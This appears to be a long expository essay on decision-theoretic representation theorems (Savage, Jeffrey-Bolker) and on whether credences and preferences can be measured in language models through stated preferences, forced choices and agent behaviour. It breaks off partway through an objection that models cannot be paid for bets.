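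Savage wanted to learn about beliefs from choices because he didn't see what answers to direct questions about probability had to do with any other behaviour. But he also described a compromise: asking a person what she *would* do in a given situation. He thought that using this method to study how people actually behave gave up some rigour to save expense. Giving a language model hypothetical choices in a prompt is a version of the same compromise.

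### From credences to utilities

With credences in hand, Savage proves that only the probabilities of an act's outcomes matter. If two acts each give a credence of 0.3 to winning a car and 0.7 to winning nothing, the agent must be indifferent between them, even if one depends on a horse race and the other on the weather. We can therefore treat an act with finitely many outcomes as a lottery like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, except that the probabilities are now the agent's own credences. Savage shows that P1 to P6 make preferences over these lotteries satisfy independence and continuity, and he then adapts von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof to get utilities. The expected utility of an act f is

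EU(f) = Σₓ P(f yields x) u(x)

and f ≽ g exactly when EU(f) ≥ EU(g). The utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. The credences are unique on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Savage left open whether utility could be unbounded, because assuming a bound would be mathematically awkward. He and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered that the postulates imply that utility has an upper and a lower bound.

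### Allais and Ellsberg

Allais's choices violate P2 as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. We can see this by treating the 100 tickets as states.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

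Only the shared last column changes between the two choices, so P2 requires a person who takes the safe option the first time to take it again. This holds whether or not she thinks the draw is fair, because P2 involves no probabilities.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg published another counterexample in 1961. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) presents the three-colour version. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays 1 or 0.

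| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, because they know that 30 balls are red. They also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. But the second pair of bets differs from the first only in the yellow column, which changes from 0 to 1 for both bets, so P2 forbids this combination of preferences. No credences fit these preferences either, because the first requires P(red) > P(black), while the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

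Ellsberg's example is a bigger problem than Allais's for measuring belief. A person who makes Allais's choices may still rank single-prize bets in a way that fits a probability function, so a theorem with a weaker rule for combining credences and utilities might recover her credences. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices ranks events in a way that no probability function fits. If she thinks red is more probable than black, she should also think "red or yellow" is more probable than "black or yellow", but she prefers to bet on "black or yellow".

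Savage generally replied that violations of his postulates are mistakes. He used the postulates mainly to check his own decisions for consistency, and compared a flagrant departure from them to a slip in logic. He admitted that he couldn't refute someone who says she simply prefers to violate them. He could only report that when he noticed himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. This is a persuasive defence of transitivity, but it supports P2 only if people feel a similar discomfort once they notice the yellow column. Formenti thinks that Ellsberg's choices are reasonable, at least when the stakes are high, because each preferred bet has a known probability and the alternative does not.

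If Formenti is right, P2 is too strong. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a weaker theory in 1989, *maxmin expected utility*, in which an agent has a set C of credence functions instead of just one. She values each act at its lowest expected utility across the set:

V(f) = min over P in C of EU(f), calculated with P

Suppose C contains every probability function that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is then worth 1/3, and a bet on black is worth 0 because there may be no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3, but a bet on "red or yellow" is worth only 1/3 because there may be no yellow balls. These values give Ellsberg's preferences. Schmeidler's *Choquet expected utility* accounts for them with a single function that need not be additive, so black and yellow could each have a weight of 0 while "black or yellow" has a weight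 of 2/3.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) questions whether anyone is obliged to satisfy the postulates. In his view, to analyse a decision with expected utility is to argue that it resembles a gambler's decision in a game of chance. He thinks this argument is convincing in some cases, but that a different argument is better in others.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested how well Savage's theory describes people, using an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget between three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three states, and people knew the probability of only one state, which was 1/3. Each person was scored on how closely their choices fitted a theory, with a score of 0.9 meaning that their inconsistencies wasted up to 10% of the budget. Nobody fitted subjective expected utility perfectly, and only 28.6% scored above 0.9. Under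 a looser condition that allows for several credence functions, 68.2% did. Some of that improvement arises because the looser condition is easier to satisfy, since only 39.6% scored above 0.9 on a specific model of the maxmin type. Unknown probabilities don't fully explain the poor fit to expected utility. Choices in a similar experiment with known probabilities fitted it about equally well, and only 20 of the 154 people chose in a way that was perfectly consistent with maximizing any utility function.

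If a language model bet as Ellsberg's subjects do, an experimenter using Savage's method could not derive a precise credence that the ball is black. At best, a maxmin theorem would yield a range from 0 to 2/3.

### Acts that nobody could perform

In the simplest version of Savage's theorem, the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes. The omelet problem has six outcomes and two states, so there are 36 such functions, but the man can perform only three of them. With ten states there would be about 60 million. P6 requires infinitely many states, so the agent must rank infinitely many functions.

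Many of these functions are impossible, not just unavailable. For example, one outcome in the omelet problem is "five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed". The corresponding constant act would have to produce this outcome even when the sixth egg is rotten, but then there is no good egg to destroy besides the five in the omelet.

Describing outcomes more loosely would avoid such cases, but it makes P3 doubtful, as an example from Savage shows. He considers a person who is about to go on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was not going to be near water. If the outcomes are "owning a bathing suit" and "owning a tennis racket", her preferences violate P3. Savage's solution is to describe the outcomes in more detail, for instance as "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting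 on a beach with a new racket while everyone else swims. P3 now looks reasonable, but constant acts look impossible, since one of them would have to provide a refreshing swim even at a picnic far from any water.

Savage knew that the things people treat as outcomes rarely have the same value in every state. Someone choosing between a convertible and a sedan may think of each car as an outcome, but the convertible's value depends on whether they get a long holiday somewhere warm. Savage conceded that an outcome in his strict sense is an idealization that "can perhaps never be well approximated". In practice, he said, people reason about *small worlds*, simplified decisions in which something like "a convertible" stands in for an outcome. P3 holds in a small world only if none of the events in it would change the agent's ranking of these stand-ins. Savage found it difficult to say how people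 should choose a small world.

We can ask a person to imagine impossible acts and rank those too, but Savage defined preference by what an agent would choose, and nobody can choose an act that cannot exist. A prompt can describe such an act to a language model: "Option A: a refreshing swim if the picnic is by the lake, and a refreshing swim if it is in the desert." If the model picks this option, we may not know whether it ranked the impossible act or assumed, without saying so, that the desert has a swimming pool.

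### Propositions that receive no credence

Even if an agent satisfies all seven postulates, the theorem assigns credences only to events. Elliott objects that this leaves out many propositions in which agents obviously have credences. For example, he is confident that he will eat dinner tomorrow. But whether he does depends partly on what he chooses, and Savage's states don't specify his choices. Every state is therefore compatible with both his eating dinner and his not eating it, so no set of states is equivalent to the proposition that he will.

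Elliott argues that the problem affects any theorem that treats acts as functions from states to outcomes, including theorems that drop constant acts or expected utility. A proposition is not an event if even one state is compatible with both its truth and its falsity. Some states must leave the choice of act open, or we could never compare two acts in the same state. Some must also leave the outcome open, or the choice of act would never affect the outcome.

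We could extend the credence function to cover the missing propositions, but preferences over acts would barely constrain the extension. Many extensions would fit those preferences equally well, including some that violate the laws of probability. We could instead say that Savage's function describes only some of an agent's credences, but Elliott doubts that this works. If we need other evidence to settle an agent's credence about dinner, such as how the agent responds to new information, the same evidence should presumably count when we settle its credence in rain. Preferences would then not fully determine even the credences that Savage's theorem provides.

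The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn would deny that some of these credences exist, because he thinks it absurd for a person to have a probability for something she can simply decide to do. Elliott disagrees. He knows that he usually picks caffeinated drinks, so he can be confident today that he will pick one tomorrow, and confident afterward that he did. On Spohn's view, this confidence has to disappear at the moment of choice and then come back, which the usual Bayesian rule for updating credences on evidence doesn't allow.

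To see how much the objection matters for language models, suppose a model working as a programming assistant must decide whether to run a command that frees up disk space. We might want its credence in any of the following.

| Proposition | Does Savage's theorem give a credence? |
|---|---|
| Last night's backup is complete. | Yes, since the choice doesn't affect it. |
| The command would delete the only copy of the file. | Yes, if the states specify what each act would bring about. |
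| The model will run the command. | No, since this is an act. |
| The file will still exist tomorrow. | No, if this depends on the choice. |
| The thousandth decimal digit of π is even. | Only 0 or 1. |

Most questions about a model's factual knowledge resemble the first row, and Elliott's objection doesn't affect them. We can also derive the credences in the second row, about what the model's actions would cause, by using Savage's remedy for the cook who isn't sure what a rotten egg does to an omelet. But we can't derive the model's forecasts of its own behaviour or of anything that depends on it, which are among the credences we would most like to have if we are worried about what the model might do.

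The last row shows a separate limitation. Savage pointed out that someone whose behaviour is perfectly logical cannot be uncertain about a mathematical question that has a provable answer. So the theorem can't represent a model as 70% sure of its answer to an arithmetic problem, even though people who use models for mathematics often want to know how sure the model is. We could still list "even" and "odd" as two states, but one of them would be logically impossible.

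We can recover some of the missing forecasts by changing the decision. While the model is choosing whether to run the command, running it does not count as an event. But we can ask a second copy of the model to choose between a prize if the first copy runs the command and the same prize if a series of coin flips gives a certain sequence. What the first copy does is an event for the second copy, so four or five such choices would measure the second copy's credence as they did Nora's. The first copy might not share that credence, because it works from a different prompt.

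## Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem on preferences over propositions

Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank impossible acts, and it gives no credences in the agent's own choices. Both problems arise because Savage treats acts, states and outcomes as different kinds of thing. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, an agent ranks *propositions*, such as "it will rain tomorrow", "I will win the raffle" and "I will take the umbrella". The last is an act, which for Jeffrey is just a proposition that the agent can choose to make true.

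We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent prefers A to B when it finds A's being true more desirable than B's being true. A proposition's *desirability* measures how welcome the news would be that it is true.

### Desirability as a weighted average

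Suppose a proposition A can be true in several mutually exclusive ways, A₁ to Aₙ. Jeffrey's rule for its desirability V(A) is

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ | A) V(Aᵢ)

where P(Aᵢ | A) is the agent's credence in Aᵢ given that A is true.

*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) applies the rule to "a refreshing swim with friends", which Savage had used as an example of an outcome. Suppose someone thinks she has a 10% chance of getting cramp if she swims, and the swim has a desirability of −20 with cramp and 10 without. The desirability of swimming is then 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

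The rule gives the same answer however finely we divide a proposition. Suppose she thinks she has a 2% chance of drowning if she gets cramp while swimming, with a desirability of −510 if she drowns and −10 if she doesn't. The desirability of swimming with cramp is still 0.02 × (−510) + 0.98 × (−10) = −20, so the desirability of swimming is still 7.

Broome uses the example to question whether anything is an outcome in Savage's sense, which is something whose value doesn't depend on probabilities, because whatever happens to us could later turn out well or badly. He allows that complete possible worlds might qualify, but Bolker's version of the theory excludes them from the ranking.

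Because the rule uses credences conditional on A, the agent doesn't have to find states that are independent of her acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. How long she will live matters to her decision but also depends on it, so in Savage's theory she would need different states, such as how her body tends to react to smoking. In Jeffrey's theory she can consider how long she is likely to live if she quits and how long if she doesn't.

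However, an act can be good news without being a good choice. Broome considers a prisoner's dilemma between self-interested twins who think very much alike. If both act nicely they get 5 each, and if both act nastily they get 1 each. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you are 90% confident that your twin will do whatever you do. Acting nicely has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't influence hers, and you get more by being nasty whatever she does, so most people conclude that you should be nasty. Broome considers this a serious weakness in Jeffrey's theory as an account of decision but not as an account of value, since it would be better for you if you acted nicely.

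An agent's choices may therefore differ from its ranking by desirability, and the theorem requires the ranking. Elliott thinks this makes Jeffrey's theory less attractive to philosophers who want to explain beliefs in terms of behaviour. On his reading, a preference between propositions is a mental state rather than a disposition to choose.

### Bolker's axioms

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which rankings of propositions fit Jeffrey's rule. He published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and discussed its interpretation in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). His theorem has five conditions:

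- **Complete atomless algebra.** If the agent's set of propositions contains A, it also contains not-A, and if it contains some propositions, even infinitely many, it also contains the proposition that at least one of them is true. Every possible proposition can be divided into two narrower possible ones. *Example:* "it will rain" divides into "it will rain and this coin will land heads" and "it will rain and this coin will not land heads".
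- **Ordering.** The ranking is complete and transitive. It covers every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one.
- **Averaging.** Suppose A and B are incompatible. If A ≻ B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B". *Example:* if a woman would rather visit Rome than Oslo, the news that she will visit exactly one of them is better than "only Oslo" and worse than "only Rome".
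- **Impartiality.** Suppose A and B are incompatible and equally desirable, and C is incompatible with both and not equally desirable. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she remains indifferent when we replace C with any other proposition that meets the same conditions.
- **Continuity.** Suppose a sequence of ever broader propositions approaches A, or a sequence of ever narrower ones does. Anything strictly better than A is strictly better than every proposition from some point in the sequence onward, and likewise for anything strictly worse.

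Averaging also excludes any proposition with a credence of zero. If B had no chance of being true, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, even when A is better than B. Bolker therefore left such propositions out of the agent's algebra.

The averaging axiom is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom or Savage's sure-thing principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it does not directly conflict with Allais's choices. It also does not require the agent to combine prizes with arbitrary events, because the agent evaluates "A or B" using the probabilities it already assigns to A and B.

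### How impartiality tests for equal probability

Suppose Omar has an unopened letter. His credence is 0.3 that it is from his bank, 0.1 that it is from the water company, 0.1 that it is from an old friend, and 0.5 that it is from someone else. He finds letters from the bank and the water company equally dull, and each has a desirability of 0. A letter from the friend has a desirability of 10.

If he learns that the letter is from the bank or the friend, the chance that it is from the friend is 0.1/0.4, so the news has a desirability of 2.5. If he learns that it is from the water company or the friend, the chance is 0.1/0.2 and the desirability is 5. He prefers the second news because he thinks the water company is a less likely sender than the bank. He would be indifferent only if he thought the two equally likely.

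In general, suppose A and B both have desirability v, and C has desirability w. Then

V(A or C) = (P(A)v + P(C)w) / (P(A) + P(C))

and the formula for "B or C" is the same with P(B) in place of P(A). If v and w differ, the two are equal exactly when P(A) = P(B). We could also test Omar with a court summons, at a desirability of −10. "Bank or summons" would then be better than "water company or summons" if the summons were as likely as the friend's letter, so his preference would reverse. But a tie would still be a tie, and this is what impartiality requires.

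Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome similarly complains that we can explain why the test works only by using the weighted-average rule that the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect, since we need expected utility to explain why a bet on the more likely event is better.

### Many credence functions for one ranking

Bolker proved that if a ranking satisfies these conditions, there is a credence function P and a desirability function V such that A ≽ B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B). But P and V are less unique than their counterparts in Savage's theorem (where uniqueness depends on an assumption about utility). If P and V fit a ranking, so do

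P′(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. Here ⊤ is a proposition that must be true, such as "it will rain or it won't".

1. ad − bc > 0
2. cV(⊤) + d = 1
3. cV(A) + d > 0 for every A in the ranking

No other pairs fit. The third condition keeps every credence positive, and the second makes the credence in ⊤ equal to 1. The first preserves the ranking, as we can see from the difference between two transformed desirabilities:

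V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc)(V(A) − V(B)) / ((cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d))

The denominator is positive, so V′(A) is greater than V′(B) exactly when V(A) is greater than V(B).

Suppose Lena has applied for a visa, and the consulate will either grant it or refuse it. She has credence 0.5 in each outcome and assigns desirability 1 to a grant and −1 to a refusal, so V(⊤) is 0. Taking a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 satisfies the first two conditions, and it satisfies the third as long as no proposition has a desirability of −2 or below.

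| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consulate grants the visa | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The consulate refuses the visa | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| ⊤ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both pairs rank the grant first, ⊤ second and the refusal last. Multiplying credence by desirability gives 0.5 for the grant and −0.5 for the refusal in both cases. We can't tell from this ranking whether Lena thinks a refusal is fairly likely and bad, or half as likely and twice as bad.

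More detailed questions would not help settle her credence in the grant if the visa were the only thing she cared about. Every proposition would then have a desirability between −1 and 1, and any c strictly between −1 and 1 would preserve her ranking, however many coin tosses and other details we added. Her credence in the grant would be (1 + c)/2, which could be any number between 0 and 1.

The different credence functions even disagree about which propositions are more probable. In the first pair, "the consulate grants the visa and two fair coin tosses don't both land heads" has a credence of 0.375, less than the 0.5 for a refusal. In the second, it has a credence of 0.5625, more than the 0.25 for a refusal. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that such disagreement is unavoidable. By a theorem of Villegas, two probability functions on an algebra this rich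 must be identical if they order all the propositions in the same way.

Some credences are unique, though. If A is as desirable as ⊤, the factor cV(A) + d equals 1, so, as Broome notes, no transformation can change A's credence. Lena doesn't care how a coin lands, so her credence in heads is 0.5 in both pairs. The ratio between the credences of two equally desirable propositions is also fixed, because a transformation multiplies both credences by the same factor.

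The range of possible credences also shrinks if the agent cares much more about other things. Suppose the grant and the refusal still have desirabilities of 1 and −1, but the desirabilities of other propositions in Lena's ranking range from −10 to 10. The third condition now limits c to between −0.1 and 0.1, so her credence in the grant must be between 0.45 and 0.55.

### Repairs and their costs

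If the desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, the range shrinks to a single number. Any positive c would make cV(A) + d negative for a sufficiently bad proposition, and any negative c would do so for a sufficiently good one. So c must be 0 and d must be 1, which makes P′ the same as P. Desirability is then unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Savage's postulates don't allow unbounded utility, partly because of the *St. Petersburg paradox*. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize has a utility of 2 if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because it doesn't allow an experimenter to create a new option by attaching prizes to coin tosses. But Broome sees no clear way to describe what makes a ranking unbounded.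 Such a ranking must have no best or worst proposition, but so do some bounded rankings, and he finds Jeffrey's exact condition opaque. An experimenter also couldn't verify that condition from a finite number of comparisons.

A second repair is to collect judgments of likelihood as well as preferences. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts with two rankings of propositions, one by confidence and one by preference. If each ranking satisfies suitable axioms and the two fit together, the credence function is unique, and desirability is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero. In Lena's case, one extra judgment would be enough. If she considers a grant and a refusal equally likely, then (1 + c)/2 = ½, so c = 0.

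Joyce's theorem also works for different views about the twins. It uses rankings made under a supposition, such as "suppose I act nicely". We can treat the supposition as evidence about what the other twin will do, or consider only what the act would cause.

The obvious drawback is that we no longer derive credences from preferences alone, though Joyce doesn't regard this as a loss. He thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire, and that trying to do so forces theorists to make excessive structural demands on preferences. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives a supporting example. Two people in a state of nirvana might be indifferent between everything and still disagree about what is likely to happen, so no theorem could derive their different credences from their preferences alone.

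The drawback may be larger for a language model. An experimenter would have to ask it questions like "Which is more likely, a grant or a refusal?", and its answers might imitate what people write, just as a stated probability might. Still, the experimenter can check whether the answers fit with the model's preferences.

The third repair adds new propositions to the ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Bradley proved in 1998 that adding indicative conditionals, statements of the form "if A, then B", makes the credences unique, provided the preferences satisfy further axioms. Desirability is again unique up to a positive affine transformation.

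To see why conditionals help, suppose we ask Lena how welcome it would be to learn that "if the coin lands heads, the consulate grants the visa, and if it lands tails, the consulate refuses". If she values this as an even gamble between the two results, its value under the first pair in the table is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as ⊤. Under the second pair, its value is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × (−2), or about −0.67, which is worse than ⊤. We could therefore tell which pair is right from whether she ranks it equal to ⊤ or below it.

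Asking the same question without conditionals does not distinguish the two pairs. "Either heads and a grant, or tails and a refusal" has a desirability of 0 in both, because each half keeps its own probability. In the second pair, the half with the refusal is three times as bad but a third as likely.

Bradley's repair brings back something very close to Ramsey's gambles. Bolker and Jeffrey attributed the difference in uniqueness to gambles, since other theories get tighter results by having the agent rank a richer set of options, some of them causally impossible. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that people could keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. Under this repair, Lena doesn't have to believe that a coin could decide visa applications, but she does have to judge how good it would be if one did.

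We also need an account of what conditionals mean. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory to propositions about what would have happened, using a more complex system of possible worlds. They can then treat the common choices in Allais's paradox as maximizing desirability, because winning nothing can be worse for someone who could have had a sure prize.

### Ranking sentences with a language model

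Jeffrey's theory looks better suited to language models than Savage's. We can ask a model which of two sentences would be better news if true, and researchers have already had models rank sentences that describe outcomes. Jeffrey's theory also doesn't require preferences about outcomes in circumstances where they couldn't occur, such as a refreshing swim in the desert, as Savage's does.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general argument for applying Jeffrey's framework to agents that are part of the world they reason about. It proposes that a decision theory should cover every proposition an agent can entertain, including those about itself, and leave out anything the agent considers impossible. Jeffrey's framework can do both. For a programming assistant, "I will run the command" and "the file will still exist tomorrow" both belong in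 the ranking, so both receive credences.

The axioms are also easy to turn into prompts. To check averaging, we could ask a model to compare "the school will receive only a library", "the school will receive only a noticeboard" and "the school will receive one of the two, but not both". The model should rank the last between the other two.

However, a ranking of sentences does not by itself give a ranking of propositions. "The backup is complete" is true in the same worlds as "the backup is complete and the coin landed heads, or the backup is complete and the coin did not land heads". If a model ranks one of these sentences above the other, the proposition they both express has no consistent place in its ranking. Mathematical claims also remain a problem, because a false one is true in no possible world and the ranking therefore excludes it.

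Atomlessness is harder to satisfy. A model has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so we can present it with only finitely many propositions, some of which we can't divide any further. Adding coin tosses postpones the problem, but ten tosses already divide every proposition into 1,024 parts, and the model would have to rank combinations of those parts consistently. Joyce treats such requirements as conditions on how an agent *could* extend its ranking, as Jeffrey treated completeness, but this doesn't supply the missing comparisons. If all we know is that a model ranks the grant above ⊤ and ⊤ above the refusal, its ranking is compatible with any credence in the grant and any desirabilities that put the grant above the refusal.

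We may be able to avoid this problem by also collecting judgments of likelihood. Elliott's *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives conditions under which a finite preference ranking and a finite confidence ranking together determine a unique probability function.

Even a model with an atomless ranking might not have unique credences. If it doesn't care whether Lima is further south than Darwin, and so ranks that proposition level with ⊤, the ranking fixes its credence in the proposition. Credences are least constrained for the propositions the model cares about most. Suppose one pair of credence and desirability functions that fits the ranking has desirabilities from −10 to 10, and gives a patient's recovery a credence of 0.5 and a desirability of 8, with −8 for no recovery. Since c can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1, the same ranking fits any credence in recovery between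 0.1 and 0.9.

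## What could count as a preference of a language model

Every theorem so far assumes a preference ordering. That assumption is usually safe with people, since a head teacher who picks a library over a noticeboard presumably wants the library. But a language model might pick the library only because "library" is a likely next word.

Predicting text doesn't rule out having preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that we can't infer how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains. Their argument concerns belief, but it applies equally well to preference. A network might predict text partly by ranking outcomes, and we need evidence to tell whether it does.

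A preference is about an outcome, and it produces choices only in combination with beliefs. So if a model has a preference, its answer should stay the same when we reword the options and change when we tell it something that makes an option less attractive. Evidence of a preference could come from the model's stated preferences, its choices when it has to pick an option, or its behavior when it can act.

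### What a model says it prefers

We could ask a model whether it would rather a school received a library or a noticeboard. Its answer may come from the assistant persona's training, whether it picks one or says it has no preferences. Savage's complaint about direct questions also applies, because it isn't obvious how the answer relates to anything else the model does. A stated preference is better evidence if it predicts the model's choices when nobody is asking about its preferences.

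In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for this connection. They wrote 23 general questions about principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each to a model in ten paraphrases. They then compared how often the model chose a principle in its answers with how often it followed that principle in specific scenarios. The two frequencies differed by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and by 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For one question about risk, GPT-4.1's difference was 1, the largest possible.

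These numbers probably overstate the inconsistency. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in the matching scenario the model plays Peter, who must choose between Veronica and Flora. A model could be right about people in general and still choose differently as Peter. Another question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, but in the matching scenario the model must complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", which leaves no neutral answer. In the scenario about sacrificing lives, one version raises the number of victims from one to two, and someone could reasonably accept the first trade but not the second. Even so, differences this large give us little reason to treat a model's stated principles as its preference ordering.

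### What a model picks in a forced choice

A forced choice gives us the relation that the theorems use. The experimenter describes two options, one of which is a library, labels them A and B, and accepts only a letter as the answer. Picking the library counts as a preference for it only if the model still picks it when the experimenter swaps the labels. The choice should also depend on what the model believes about the library. If we add that the library will never open and the model still picks it, the model was probably responding to the word "library".

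Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use forced choices between investments, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. They prove that the way a program samples the letter is formally a *random utility model*. In this economic model of noisy choice, each option has a fixed utility, a random term is added every time, and the person picks the option with the highest total. For a token k with score xₖ, the total is

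Uₖ = xₖ + Tεₖ

where T is the temperature and the random terms εₖ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With only two tokens, the model picks A when T(ε_B − ε_A) is less than x_A − x_B. The difference between two Gumbel terms follows a logistic distribution, so

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_A − x_B)/T))

which is the ordinary sampling formula for two tokens.

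Suppose A is a library with a score of 5 and B is a set of microscopes with a score of 3.5.

| Temperature | Difference in scores | Difference divided by temperature | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 95% |

An observer who knows the temperature, T, can calculate the difference in scores from the frequencies, because multiplying the logarithm of the odds by T gives 1.5 in both rows. An economist who studies people has to make assumptions about the noise to do this. With a language model, the user sets the noise, and if the developer has released the weights, the experimenter can read the scores directly.

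We can't conclude that the scores are the model's utilities, because the same mathematics fits any list of positive probabilities. Take a loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. If we give each face a score equal to the logarithm of its probability and set T to 1, the die fits the definition of a random utility maximizer, with six as its highest-utility outcome. Similarly, given the prompt "New Orleans is in", which Herrmann and Levinstein use to explain how models work, a good model scores "Louisiana" far above "banana", but this doesn't mean that it wants New Orleans to be in Louisiana.

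A token's score also belongs to a particular prompt, whereas a preference concerns an outcome that many prompts can describe. To connect the two, Buchanan and Foster assume that

xₖ(prompt) = κVₖ + ζ(prompt)

where Vₖ is the utility of the option that token k stands for, κ is a positive constant that is the same for every prompt, and ζ is a shift that affects all the tokens in a prompt equally and so cancels out of any comparison. This assumption could easily be false. Within one prompt the scores are just numbers, so they always give a transitive ranking, but nothing in the network's design guarantees that the rankings from different prompts fit together. Buchanan and Foster accept this and test it separately.

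Swapping the labels shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose A leads by 1.5 when it stands for the library and by 0.5 when it stands for the microscopes. If the letter A adds a constant α and the library is worth d more than the microscopes, then α + d = 1.5 and α − d = 0.5. This gives α = 1 and d = 0.5, so two thirds of the library's original lead came from its label.

Buchanan and Foster required models to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. The scores are much less informative when a model writes out its reasoning, because once the text says "so the library is the better gift", the score for A will be far ahead whether or not the decision was close. The model's overall chance of picking A is then an average over all the reasoning it might have written, and we would have to estimate it by running the model many times.

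### What an agent does in a task

A *language agent* is a program that runs a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model writes, such as searching the web or editing a file, and feeds the results back into the prompt. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023, which keep a written record of their goals and observations. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory of the form "You desire that P". The sentence about the party counts as a desire because it disposes the agent to act in ways that would tend to make the party successful, given what the agent observes.

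Other philosophers put less weight on where the goal is stored. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe *interpretationism* as the view that a system has desires if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require robust dispositions to act, which a single reply can't establish. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) starts from the everyday practice of attributing beliefs and desires to language models, but allows that evidence could overturn it. It recommends more caution about attributing consciousness, which is metaphysically more demanding.

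An obstacle is a good test of robustness. Suppose we ask an agent to book a room for a party, and the booking site is down. If the agent looks for a phone number, and then for another venue when nobody answers, the goal explains three different actions that have little in common as text. A sceptic can reply that the network is predicting what a determined party planner would do next. An interpretationist can agree and still attribute the desire to the agent, because prediction is how this agent pursues its goal.

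However, a single goal reveals very little of a preference ordering. We can infer from the agent's behaviour that it ranks a party above no party, and perhaps nothing else. To learn more, we would have to make goals compete, for instance by giving the agent a budget that covers either live music or dinner. We should also leave the trade-off out of its instructions, because if we tell the agent that music matters twice as much as dinner, we will recover the utilities that we supplied.

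### The payment objection

Even if models have preferences of some kind, Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we can use bets to find out what they believe. Their argument has five steps:

1. We can learn which of two propositions a person thinks more likely with bets like Savage's. We can also learn her credence in a proposition P by paying her according to the *Brier score*. She announces a number x, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if P is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false.
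2. These methods work because she wants the money. If her credence is 0.7, she expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 75 cents from announcing 0.9.
3. A language model can't receive payment.
4. Even if it had a bank account, it is unclear that it would care about money.
5. Betting and scoring methods are therefore ineffective for language models.

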